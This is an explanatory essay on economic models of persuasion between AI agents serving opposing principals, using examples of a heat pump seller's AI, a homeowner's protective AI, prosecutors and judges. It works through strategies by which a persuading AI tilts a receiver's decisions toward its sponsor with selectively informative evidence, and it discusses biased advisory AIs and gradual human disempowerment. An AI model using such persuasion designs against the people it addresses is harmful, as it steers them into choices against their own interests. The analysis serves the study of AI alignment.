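# Persuasion contests between AI agents that serve opposing principals

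## How a persuasion contest is modelled

In a persuasion contest between AI agents, one party's AI system tries to influence a decision that belongs to someone else, whose own AI system handles the messages first. Economists have long studied the human version, such as prosecutors facing judges, lobbyists facing politicians, and sellers facing buyers. Their models give fairly definite answers about when a decision maker gains from listening to an interested party, but those answers depend on assumptions that may hold less well for AI. The decision maker may end up better informed, decide exactly as if nobody had said anything, or drift toward the side with more resources.

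### The parties

Suppose a heat pump company's AI writes a separate pitch for every household. A homeowner does not know whether a heat pump would suit her house. Her own AI reads the pitch before she does and can block, shorten, check or answer it.

The company and the homeowner are the principals, the parties the two AIs work for. The company's AI is the persuading AI, which selects or produces evidence and argument to secure a sale. The homeowner's AI is the protective AI. The homeowner is also the receiver, the human who gets whatever evidence and argument come through and has to decide.

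Retailers already disagree about whether to let such a contest happen. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes stores setting different limits on what shopping agents can do on their sites, with Amazon blocking outside agents. It also matters who controls the agent meant to protect the shopper, because if the seller's platform runs it, both agents serve the seller. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), a position paper, contrasts agents that users control with agents run by the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce.

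Much AI safety research is about whether an AI does what its principal wants. But even if the homeowner's AI and the company's AI both do, the homeowner can still buy the wrong heating system, because the company's AI did its job well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it, partly because companies can turn growing economic power into influence over policy and public opinion.

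In a later essay, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit considers the obvious reply that every person could be given a loyal AI. Kulveit grants that this would help at the margin, but argues that companies and states would have AIs too and could pay for stronger ones. In a lawsuit between "my o5-mini-cheap" and "corporate o8-maxed-inference" (imaginary product names for a cheap model and a lavishly funded one), Kulveit would bet on the cheap one losing, but would like a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the outcome. The economics of persuasion offers a start on such a theory, although its basic model covers incentives and leaves out cognitive power.

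### A prosecutor and a judge

The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge must convict or acquit a defendant without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. The defendant's actual guilt or innocence is called the state. The judge's probability of guilt is called the prior before seeing any evidence and the posterior afterwards. The judge and the prosecutor share a prior of 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and therefore convicts whenever the posterior is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

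The prosecutor's power comes from choosing the investigation: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness. The model treats an investigation as an experiment, a rule that fixes how likely each message is in each state. Commitment means that the prosecutor chooses this rule openly and must then report the result truthfully, whatever it is.

If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge's belief that a defendant is guilty stays at 0.3, and the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads the judge to convict only the guilty, who are 30% of defendants. Liang (2022), in the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses ten defendants, three guilty and seven innocent, to show how the prosecutor can do better. A perfect investigation puts only the three guilty defendants in a bin marked "convict". A less precise investigation can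 put innocent defendants in the bin too. With one innocent defendant added, the posterior probability of guilt is 3/4, and the judge still convicts everyone in the bin. With two it is 3/5, and with three it is 3/6, exactly the threshold, where the judge still convicts because the model breaks ties in the persuader's favour. A fourth would lower the posterior to 3/7 and the judge would acquit the whole bin, so the prosecutor stops at three.

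In probabilities, the best investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones:

- chance of a "guilty" report: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6
- chance of guilt given a "guilty" report: 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Out of ten verdicts, three convictions and four acquittals are correct, so the judge is right 70% of the time. A judge who acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence would be right equally often. The investigation carries information, since an "innocent" report is conclusive, but the judge gets no benefit from it.

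If the investigation reported "guilty" every time, a rational judge who knew of that policy would learn nothing from the report and would acquit based on the prior, as Dughmi and Xu (2016) point out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*. The six "guilty" reports are believable because the investigation clears the other four defendants.

### Does a sales AI commit?

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) interprets commitment as fixing the weights of a particular model version (the numbers set by training) and deploying it. This makes commitment a weaker assumption for a sales bot than it may seem, because fixing the weights settles in advance how the model will continue any conversation. The chatbot's fixed policy is then an experiment in the technical sense, because it determines how likely the homeowner is to get each message for each kind of house.

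Kamenica and Gentzkow list other settings where the assumption is reasonable. US law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers have to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. With a free software trial, the customer sees both the test and the result. The persuader can withhold part of a result without changing the outcomes, as long as the receiver knows which experiment took place and can verify what the persuader reports. Dughmi and Xu add that long repeated dealings can replace a formal commitment, because a persuader who wants to be believed later has to limit exaggeration now.

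The assumption that the sender commits to a policy still fits AI only loosely, because a company can rewrite its model's instructions overnight and few customers will ever see the policy. How much this matters is not settled. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that the prosecutor gains from commitment if and only if the best investigation involves randomness. A prosecutor free to choose what to say case by case would call all seven innocent defendants guilty, and only a binding rule keeps the number at three.

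*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) is more favourable to persuaders. It finds an equilibrium in which the persuader does as well as with commitment, provided the receiver has a "punishing" action available. If the persuader cares only about the decision, as a salesman does, this action can be the option the persuader likes least. But if the persuader might be running several experiments, a good result from any one of them has to be stronger evidence to convince the receiver. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no persuader does better in another communication game than in theirs, so a prosecutor facing a judge who reasons correctly cannot exceed the 60% conviction rate.

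### Choosing a spread of beliefs

The prosecutor's problem has a general solution. Any experiment splits the prior into several posteriors, each with some probability. The prosecutor's best one produces a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4 and a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6. The average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the prior again. This holds for every experiment, as long as the receiver updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If μ₀ is the prior and τ(μ) the probability of ending at posterior μ, then

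Σ τ(μ) · μ = μ₀.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that every spread of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some experiment. The persuader can therefore choose the spread with the highest expected utility first, then find the experiment that produces it. In that experiment, the probability of message s in state ω has to be μₛ(ω) · τ(μₛ) / μ₀(ω). For a "guilty" report on an innocent defendant, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before.

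A graph of the persuader's payoff against the receiver's belief shows which spread is best. The prosecutor's payoff is zero until belief reaches 0.5 and one from there on. A string pulled tight over this graph would rise in a straight line from zero to one at a belief of 0.5 and then run flat. Its height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the persuader can get, here 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and persuasion helps whenever the string is above the graph at the prior. Silence is best if the payoff curve is concave (bowed upward), because the string then follows the curve, and full disclosure is best if it is convex (sagging).

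How much a lobbyist reveals can depend more on the form of the disagreement than on its size. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a lobbyist may commission a study for a well-meaning politician. The lobbyist's ideal policy puts some weight on what is best for society and the rest on a fixed target. The lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study if the weight on society's interest is above one half and no study if it is below, however extreme the fixed target is. The model therefore predicts no slanted studies, yet industry-funded studies often seem slanted. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs may differ from those in the example.

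"Bayesian Persuasion" also models a firm selling to one consumer, who is unsure how well the product fits and would not buy without more information. The firm's best trial or demonstration leaves the consumer either certain that the product doesn't fit or just confident enough to buy, and the firm captures all the consumer surplus. To use the numbers from the paper's prosecutor example, suppose heat pumps suit three houses in ten and are worth the price when the chance of a fit is at least one half. An AI selling them can truthfully tell four households in ten that a heat pump won't suit them and sell to the other six, three of which will have bought the wrong thing.

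### More and less informative evidence

One experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can produce the second, which is then called a garbling of the first. The prosecutor's investigation is a garbling of the perfect one. The noise leaves every "guilty" report unchanged and changes each "innocent" report to "guilty" with probability 3/7.

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one experiment is more informative than another in this ordering exactly when every decision maker, with any prior and any payoffs, does at least as well with the first. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states that garbling can lower expected utility or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. This applies to a protective AI that filters messages only by deleting or shortening them, because such filtering is garbling.

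Blackwell's standard is so demanding that it leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. More informative evidence can also fail to improve a particular decision. In Liang's example, a state is equally likely to be one of two things, and a test identifies it correctly three times in four. Running the test twice is more informative than running it once, but someone who only has to name the state will be right three times in four either way, because the second result either agrees with the first or produces a tie. Whether a contest has left somebody usefully better informed therefore has to be judged by their decisions.

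### Informed, neutralized, tilted

The comparison is always with the same receiver, with the same prior, deciding without the contest.

- The receiver is informed if her expected payoff is higher than it would have been. The measure is Liang's value of a signal, the best expected payoff with the evidence minus the best without it. In an experiment with known right answers and equal stakes, that is the rise in the share of correct decisions.
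- The contest is neutralized if she makes the same decisions as before in every state. The measure is the rate of each decision, compared state by state. Equal totals are not enough, since they can hide errors that cancel out.
- Her decisions are tilted if they move toward the option one side prefers and her expected payoff does not rise.

These cover every case when there are two options and the receiver would otherwise always pick the same one. The prosecutor's choices illustrate each case.

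| Investigation | Convicted | Verdicts that are right | Judge's average posterior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or "guilty" every time | 0% | 70% | 0.3 | neutralized |
| Perfect | 30% | 100% | 0.3 | informed |
| "Guilty" for all the guilty and 1/7 of the innocent | 40% | 90% | 0.3 | informed, with all errors favouring the prosecutor |
| "Guilty" for all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent | 60% | 70% | 0.3 | tilted |

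The third row is probably the most common case in practice, and it requires a second number: the share of decisions a side wins minus the share it would win if the receiver knew the state. This excess is 10 percentage points in the third row and 30 in the fourth. With no evidence it is minus 30, because a judge who acquits everyone errs in the defendants' favour. To test whether resources tilt decisions, an experimenter can keep the facts fixed and swap which side gets the stronger AI or the larger budget. The facts then can't explain any change in the decisions.

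"Payoff" is measured by the receiver's own preferences, which sometimes leads to odd results. Dughmi and Xu describe an investor who wants short-term returns and a financial adviser who wants long-term ones. Each of two stocks is equally likely to have low, moderate or high short-term returns, and only moderate stocks do well in the long run. Both full disclosure and silence give the adviser an expected long-term return of 1/3. The adviser's best policy is to recommend the moderate stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise to recommend either at random, which raises the expected return to 5/9. The investor's expected short-term return barely changes. Under the definition, this is almost a pure tilt, although many people would say the adviser helped the investor.

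### Average belief and average decisions

The judge's average posterior equals the prior in every row of the table. The probability of a message times the posterior it produces is the probability that the message and guilt occur together. Adding these up over all the messages gives the probability of guilt, which is the prior. A judge who expected to be more convinced tomorrow, on average, should be more convinced already. So no persuading AI, however capable, can shift the average belief of a receiver who understands how its messages come about.

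The prosecutor can still change decisions, because the verdict switches to guilty once belief in guilt reaches a threshold. Convictions rise from 0% to 60% when the prosecutor brings belief exactly to that threshold in 60% of cases, which requires making innocence certain in the other 40%.

A receiver who reads evidence correctly cannot be made worse off by it, since she can always ignore it. At worst, the persuader keeps all the gains. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, limited rationality may play a part.

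The receiver's expected average belief depends on whose prior is used to calculate it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) show in *Information Validates the Prior* that, under fairly standard conditions, an observer with a different prior expects more informative evidence to pull the receiver's average belief toward the observer's own prior. If half of all defendants were guilty, the prosecutor's investigation would return "guilty" in 5/7 of cases and the judge's average posterior would be about 0.36. This shift moves a wrong prior toward the facts, so it should not be called a tilt. If the prior matches the true frequency, the average belief can shift only if the judge misreads the evidence. A judge who took every "guilty" at face value would be certain of guilt in every case and convict all ten defendants.

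### What the basic model takes for granted

After a "guilty" report, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that gathering even a little more information would raise the judge's payoff. A second persuader with opposite interests might supply it, and under some conditions competition between persuaders reveals the whole truth. A protective AI might also supply it, but only if it knows enough. The homeowner's AI would need to know something about her house, or about the company's habits, that the pitch leaves out.

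In the model, the prosecutor can also order any investigation at no cost, whereas a heat pump maker pays for its field studies and can afford more of them than a homeowner can. The judge has unlimited attention and reads every report in full, while a homeowner may have forty pitches to read. The judge also updates correctly, allowing at each step for who chose the investigation and why. A real reader might see the same claim in five places and mistakenly count it as five pieces of evidence.

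## Why opposed persuaders can be forced to reveal the truth

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, add a defence lawyer to their courtroom example to counter the one-sided prosecutor. The defence lawyer wants an acquittal whatever the facts and can order any investigation the prosecutor can. On its own, the defence would investigate nothing, because a judge whose prior probability of guilt is 0.3 acquits everyone anyway. The prosecutor alone gets 60% of defendants convicted. When both can investigate, the judge learns the truth and convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. This is the only equilibrium outcome, meaning the only one that neither lawyer could improve on by ordering a different investigation.

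### Two lawyers and ten defendants

A perfect investigation settles a case no matter what the other lawyer orders. Either lawyer can therefore order one and ensure that the judge convicts the three guilty defendants in ten and acquits the seven innocent ones. The prosecutor won't accept fewer than three convictions in ten and the defence won't accept more, so in equilibrium the judge convicts three in ten on average.

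That gives the number of convictions but doesn't show that the right people are convicted. Suppose the prosecutor puts one innocent defendant in the "convict" group with the three guilty ones. The defence can then run a test that returns "doubtful" for every innocent defendant and for slightly less than a third of the guilty, and proves the rest guilty. The doubtful cases in the prosecutor's group are one innocent defendant and, on average, slightly less than one guilty one. Their probability of guilt is just under one half, so the judge acquits them. The prosecutor gets little more than two convictions, whereas a perfect investigation would have brought three. Each innocent defendant the prosecutor adds, up to three, lets the defence get almost one more guilty defendant acquitted. With three added, the investigation that convicted 60% of defendants when the prosecutor was alone now convicts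 almost none.

The defence has the same problem. Suppose its test leaves one of the three guilty defendants in doubt along with all the innocent ones. The prosecutor can then order an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in seven. This leaves one guilty and one innocent defendant who are both in doubt and implicated. The judge convicts them along with the two guilty defendants exposed by the defence's test, for a total of four convictions. If the defence investigates nothing, all three guilty defendants remain in doubt and the prosecutor again gets six convictions.

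### The general argument

Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove the result for any number of persuaders and any finite number of states. They assume that payoffs are zero-sum, so whatever one persuader gains the others lose, and that the errors in each persuader's experiment are independent of those in the others'.

A persuader's advantage at a given belief is their payoff there minus the payoff they would expect if the truth came out. When the judge's belief in guilt, β, is at least one half, the judge convicts. The truth would bring a conviction with probability β, so the prosecutor has an advantage of 1 − β. When β is below one half, the judge acquits and the prosecutor has a disadvantage of β. The defence's position is the reverse. In equilibrium, each persuader's advantage must average zero, since any of them can force the truth out.

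Now suppose the defence's evidence sometimes leaves the judge unsure, and that the lowest uncertain belief it produces is 0.1. The prosecutor can order an investigation with two possible results. One proves innocence. The other incriminates so strongly that even a judge at 0.1 would move up to one half. If two results would separately lead to beliefs x and y, and the prior is π, then together they lead to

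β(x, y) = (1 − π)xy / (xy − πx − πy + π).

With π = 0.3 and y = 0.1, x has to be about 0.79. When the incriminating result arrives, the defence's evidence may already have settled the case, and then the prosecutor's advantage is zero. Otherwise the judge is still unsure but holds a belief of at least one half, which gives the prosecutor an advantage. The prosecutor's average advantage is therefore above zero, which cannot happen in equilibrium, so the defence cannot have left anything hidden. The prosecutor needs such strong evidence because nobody knows in advance which result the defence will get, and a single investigation has to be strong enough to overcome every possible result.

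The receiver learns the state in every equilibrium if and only if payoffs are what Ravindran and Cui call "globally nonlinear". This means that for every pair of states, at least one persuader's payoff does not follow a straight line as the receiver's belief moves from certainty of one state to certainty of the other. A persuader whose payoff does follow a straight line has nothing to gain or lose from further evidence about which of the two states is true. When there are only two states, the condition fails only if no persuader cares what the receiver learns. The courtroom example meets the condition because the prosecutor's payoff jumps at a belief of one half.

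With more states, the result depends on what the receiver would do in each. In an example from Ravindran and Cui, an oil lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist commission reports for a politician who can pass a strong climate law, a weak one or none. The climate threat may be low, medium or high. If the politician would choose a different option for each level, she learns the level. If she would pass the strong law for both a medium and a high threat, the lobbyists may leave her unable to tell those two apart, because neither would gain from revealing the difference. When there are fewer actions than states, some states must share a best action, and the receiver may never learn which of them holds, but she still makes the decision she would have made with full knowledge. For example, a homeowner deciding whether to buy a heat pump would learn whether it suits her house, but not necessarily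 why.

Ravindran and Cui also show that persuaders whose interests are almost opposed reveal almost everything. They recommend that a decision maker who can add one more expert pick the one who disagrees most with the others. This advice is for a single decision maker. In their example of a three-voter election, competing politicians reveal everything, but two of the three voters would have been better off if nobody had learned anything.

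### Coordinated evidence and taking turns

The defence might also retest exactly the samples that the prosecutor's laboratory flagged, so its errors would depend on the prosecutor's. Gentzkow and Kamenica allow persuaders to correlate their experiments in any way. This simplifies the proof, because each persuader can then add any information to what the others reveal, though nobody can take information away. An outcome is an equilibrium exactly when no persuader wants to add anything at any belief the receiver might reach. If two persuaders are fully opposed, any addition that hurts one helps the other, so in equilibrium nothing that matters to them is left to add. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full revelation is almost the same as the one for independent experiments.

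Full revelation is an equilibrium in these models even if every persuader would prefer silence, because a persuader whose rival reveals everything cannot undo it. Gentzkow and Kamenica concede that this prediction seems unappealing. The results for opposed persuaders are more useful because they rule out every outcome except full revelation.

Persuaders can also move in turn, as when one firm sees a rival's advertising campaign before designing its own. Ravindran and Cui report Fei Li and Peter Norman's finding that persuaders who move in turn never reveal more than persuaders who move simultaneously. They add that for some payoffs, moving simultaneously guarantees full revelation but moving in turn does not, whatever the order. In the courtroom, everything is revealed either way, because a lawyer who goes first and hides something lets the other exploit the omission, and does worse than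 by revealing everything.

### What the result takes for granted

The argument needs all of the following:

- Each persuader can order any investigation, including one that settles the question.
- The receiver sees which investigations took place, and nobody can forge a result.
- The persuaders' interests are opposed on everything the receiver might learn.
- No persuader starts out with private proof of the answer.
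- As in the model with one persuader, investigations are free, and the receiver reads everything and updates correctly.

The premise about private knowledge is the least worrying. Ravindran and Cui show that when persuaders begin with some private information, the result still holds for nearly all payoffs unless that information is conclusive. This is because strong enough public evidence can outweigh anything that might be inferred from a rival's choices. The premises about access, opposition and visible investigations are harder to take for granted.

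### Persuaders who cannot reveal everything

Ravindran and Cui construct a case in which competition reveals less than a single persuader would, because each persuader has only a short menu of experiments. Two states are equally likely. One persuader wins only if the receiver's belief lands exactly on 0.25 or 0.75, and the other only if it lands on 0.26 or 0.74. Each has a good experiment that hits its own targets and a nearly useless one that moves belief from 0.5 to about 0.49 or 0.51. Either persuader alone would run its good experiment, but when they compete, both run the nearly useless one, because even that small shift in belief makes the other miss its targets. A receiver who had to name the state would be right about 75% of the time with one persuader and about 51% of the time with two.

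Nobody has payoffs like these, and full revelation can survive some restrictions on experiments. In another example, two lobbyists can choose only how many people a scientist tests for the effects of a household chemical. The truth still comes out, because a large enough sample can get as close to it as anyone likes. Persuaders need some way to get close to certainty. If nobody has measured how heat pumps perform in houses like the homeowner's, and nobody can, two opposed AIs arguing over the existing studies can't force each other to reveal the answer.

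A more common restriction is that each persuader can speak only about its own product. In Au and Kawai (2020), *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, persuaders disclose more evidence about the quality of their own proposals as competitors are added, but disclosure becomes complete only as the number of competitors approaches infinity. Ravindran and Cui note that Boleslavsky and Cotton studied two such persuaders and found a single equilibrium, which falls short of full revelation.

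A calculation in the setting of *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) shows why opposed persuaders can be forced to reveal the truth. Suppose two sellers each have a product that is good with probability 0.3, independently of the other. The buyer takes the product more likely to be good, provided that probability is at least 0.5, and tosses a coin if the two tie.

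- If both sellers report honestly, each makes a sale with probability 0.3 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.255.
- If one of them inflates its reports until "good" means only an even chance of being good, it can issue that report 60% of the time. It then sells whenever the honest rival's product is bad, with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Honesty therefore doesn't last, because the rival knows nothing about the product in question and can't expose the inflated report. In the courtroom, the other lawyer would have exposed it.

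Teja and colleagues identify the priors for which honest reporting is already an equilibrium. They also prove that a buyer can make honesty an equilibrium for any prior, and still get the highest possible payoff, by committing to a decision rule before the sellers choose their policies. The rule may involve some randomness. Keeping to it is difficult because a buyer who has seen the evidence will be tempted to take whichever product now looks better. A protective AI that decides according to a published rule might keep to it more easily than a person would.

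### Persuaders who agree on something

Real persuaders are seldom opposed on everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica vary the trial so that the defendant is a confessed terrorist and the only question is whether interrogators used torture. The lawyers still want opposite verdicts, but neither wants a terrorist organisation to learn about interrogation methods. In the model, this shared concern has a weight c. The judge still learns the truth if c is below 4, and neither lawyer reveals anything if c is above 25. At 16, the lawyers may leave the judge with any belief up to 0.25 or from 0.75 upward, so a judge who acquits at 0.25 is wrong one time in four.

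The same thing happens in their model of advertising. Two firms sell rival products, and either both products are bad, only the second is good, or both are good. The firms' interests conflict over whether only the second product is good, so the consumer finds that out for certain. Both firms want her to believe both products are good, so she may never learn whether both are good or both are bad. For the homeowner, a second heat pump company is therefore a poor substitute for a gas boiler company. The heat pump companies disagree about whose pump she should buy, but neither gains if she learns that no heat pump suits her house.

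When persuaders are not fully opposed, more competition does not always produce more information. Ravindran and Cui find cases in which adding a persuader, or increasing the disagreement between two persuaders, creates an equilibrium less informative than any that existed before. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica also conclude that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general, and they identify a condition on the experiments available to each persuader that determines whether competing persuaders can reveal less than colluding ones.

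### Evidence that persuaders can hide

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, as with a lone prosecutor, letting persuaders withhold their results doesn't change the outcome, because the receiver knows which experiments they ran. A judge who knows that the prosecutor ordered a DNA test but never hears the result can infer that it was bad for the prosecution. But if an AI searches a company's field data for the most flattering figures, outsiders may never know what else it looked at.

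Adding experts can reduce the information a decision maker gets when she can't tell an expert who found nothing from one who is hiding something. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, model experts who choose how much evidence to gather, at a cost, and then reveal only what helps them. A decision maker who hears nothing becomes sceptical, and an expert gathers evidence partly to avoid that scepticism. Other experts' evidence tends to correct the scepticism when it is wrong, so each expert gains less from investigating and investigates less. The decision maker may prefer one well-informed partisan to several poorly informed ones, even when those partisans disagree with each other.

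*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) examines how a rival affects what a persuader discloses when publishing or hiding evidence is costly. Without such costs, a rival makes no difference. If hiding is costly, a rival makes each persuader disclose more, and the decision maker always gains. If publishing is costly, a rival makes each persuader disclose less, and the decision maker can lose, even when the two are on opposite sides.

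In a made-up example, 30 of 100 houses are suitable for a heat pump. The heat pump company has conclusive evidence about 80% of the houses, chosen at random. It wants each homeowner to assign as high a probability as possible to a good fit, but publishing evidence is as bad for it as lowering that probability by 2/3. On its own, the company publishes its favourable evidence, because a homeowner who sees none puts the probability at 0.3 at most, and proof raises it to 1, a gain of at least 0.7. The 24 homeowners who see proof that their houses are suitable buy, and the other six with suitable houses don't.

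Then a boiler company arrives with conclusive evidence about six houses in seven, which it can publish for free. It reports sixty of the seventy unsuitable houses. When it says nothing about a house, the owner now has more reason to think the house is suitable, so proof from the heat pump company would raise the owner's belief by at most 0.625. That gain is too small to justify the cost of publishing, so the heat pump company stops. Neither company reports on the remaining forty houses, of which thirty are suitable and ten are not, and all forty owners buy. The owners make ten mistakes with two opposed persuaders, up from six with one.

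Regulators can penalize concealment. Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million fine that the US road safety regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. But a strict duty to disclose can backfire. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) points out that a persuader who must reveal everything may have no reason to gather evidence, because evidence does not change belief on average. In their model, greater freedom to conceal can lead to more revelation. This applies to persuaders who gain steadily as belief rises, whereas a prosecutor who needs belief to pass a threshold would still investigate.

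Some persuaders can falsify evidence at a cost as well as hide it. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find that better outside information makes falsification less worthwhile, because the persuader expects the receiver to discover more of the truth anyway.

### Competing persuaders in the laboratory

*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) tested the theory on 197 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls, and a receiver guessed its colour. In one treatment, with 92 students, a single sender earned money whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender chose between a detector that was always right, a partial one that signalled red for every red ball and for one blue ball in five, and no detector. The receiver saw which option the sender chose and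 any signal it produced.

In the other treatment, with 105 students, a second sender earned money when the receiver guessed blue. This sender saw the first sender's detector and its signal before choosing from a mirror-image set of detectors, in which the partial detector labeled one in five red balls blue. Everyone played thirty paid rounds. In theory, a sender uses the partial detector when alone and the perfect one when facing an opponent.

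| | One sender | Two opposed senders |
|---|---|---|
| First sender uses the perfect detector | 25% | 34% |
| First sender uses the partial detector | 66% | 48% |
| First sender uses no detector | 9% | 17% |
| Correct guesses possible with the signals sent | 87.9% | 95.6% |
| Correct guesses made | 86% | 93% |

Receivers did better with two senders, though the signals were less than 100% informative, the level that theory predicts. Senders used the perfect detector more often, but the increase was not statistically significant. Only about a quarter of the gain in information came from the first sender's signals becoming more informative, and the rest came from having a second source. When Wu and Ye excluded first senders who often chose no detector, and who may not have understood the game, the share from the first sender's signals rose to half.

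The first sender should have earned less by using the partial detector against an opponent, but in practice it paid about as well as the perfect one. After a "red" signal from the partial detector, the second sender's best reply was the mirror-image partial detector, but second senders chose it only 56% of the time. When the two partial detectors disagreed, the receiver should have guessed blue. Receivers did so in 77% of cases overall and 69% in the last ten rounds, so experience didn't help. The threat that keeps persuaders honest in the theory works only if rivals and receivers both respond well. Wu and Ye found that a model in which everyone makes some mistakes reproduced the first senders' preference for the partial detector.

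The experiment probably understates how much a lone persuader can reduce a receiver's accuracy, and so how much an opponent can restore. A receiver who always followed the partial detector would be right 86% of the time, compared with 70% with no information. In contrast, the prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge at 70%.

Evidence from related games is mixed. Wu and Ye report that in an experiment by Sheth (2019), where senders could hide information but not invent it, competition increased disclosure and improved receivers' results. They also report that Battaglini and colleagues (2019) had several committees advise a legislature and found no significant gain in information over a single committee, apparently because the additional advice confused the subjects who had to act on it.

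## Competition among AI providers who each want something different

The courtroom results hold only when the persuaders disagree about nearly everything the receiver might learn. Companies that sell AI advice are seldom so opposed. Most want their customers to do well, but each also wants something for itself. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues ask when a user of these companies' AIs can do as well as she would with a single, perfectly loyal AI.

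In the model, all the providers commit to their conversation policies at the same time. The user sees the policies, talks to each AI privately over several rounds, updates her beliefs and acts. She knows some things the providers don't, and they have information in common that she lacks. A provider's payoff depends only on what she does and on the state of the world, so it gains nothing from persuading her unless that changes what she does.

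### The market alignment condition

Write u(a, y) for the user's payoff from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for the payoff of provider i. The providers satisfy "market alignment" if there are weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every action a and state y.

Up to an additive constant, the user's payoff must lie within ε of some weighted average of the providers' payoffs (that is, within ε of their convex hull). No single provider's payoff has to be close to hers.

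Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers each favour one manufacturer's drugs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are two drugs and each patient responds to only one. The right drug is worth 0.4 to the doctor and the wrong one is worth nothing. Each AI shares the doctor's payoff but gets another 0.6 whenever she prescribes its sponsor's drug.

| Patient responds to | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's payoff | AI for drug A | AI for drug B | Average of the two AIs |
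|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Both AIs are badly misaligned, since each prefers its own drug for every patient. But the average of their payoffs is always exactly 0.3 above the doctor's, so the condition holds with no error.

The biases cancel because every prescription benefits one sponsor. Now suppose some patients need no drug, and leaving them untreated is worth 0.4. The average is still 0.3 too high when the doctor prescribes something, but it is exactly right when she doesn't. The AIs now share a bias toward prescribing, like two heat pump companies. The best constant correction is 0.15, halfway between 0.3 and 0, which leaves an error ε of 0.15.

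### Why somebody tells her

The first theorem assumes that a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user her best action, which is true if messages can carry everything the providers know. Under this assumption, she does at most 2ε worse in every equilibrium than she would have with the aligned AI.

The doctor's case shows why. Suppose half the patients respond to each drug, both AIs say nothing useful, and the doctor always prescribes A. The AI for drug A averages 0.8 and the AI for drug B averages 0.2. If either AI told her the truth, both would average 0.7, so the AI for drug B tells her. More generally, the doctor's payoff and the AIs' average payoff rise and fall together, so whenever she does worse than she could, at least one AI would gain by telling her what to do. She acts on the information the same way whoever supplies it. With the untreated patients added, the guarantee drops from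 0.4 to 0.1.

Unlike the full-revelation result for zero-sum persuaders, this theorem lets the providers share interests, and it concerns the best action rather than the state.

It does require providers to take account of each other. Collina and colleagues show this with the example of a trial in which two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and nothing for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 for the acquittal of an innocent defendant, 1 for the acquittal of a guilty one and nothing for a conviction. The judge's payoff is the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, so the condition holds.

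But suppose each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor investigates nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence orders an investigation that clears every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones. A cleared defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, and we assume the judge acquits at those odds. Convictions fall from 100% to 33%, but the judge is still right two thirds of the time, the same as if he convicted everyone. Two AIs built in isolation could tilt decisions in this way even though their aims satisfy the condition.

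### Users who make mistakes, and users who pick one AI

The second theorem covers a user who sometimes makes mistakes. She chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power λ times its estimated payoff, a rule that economists call quantal response. Serious mistakes are rarer than small ones, and all mistakes become rarer as λ grows. With n options, the rule lowers her expected payoff by at most ln(n)/λ, or about 0.07 for two options and a λ of 10.

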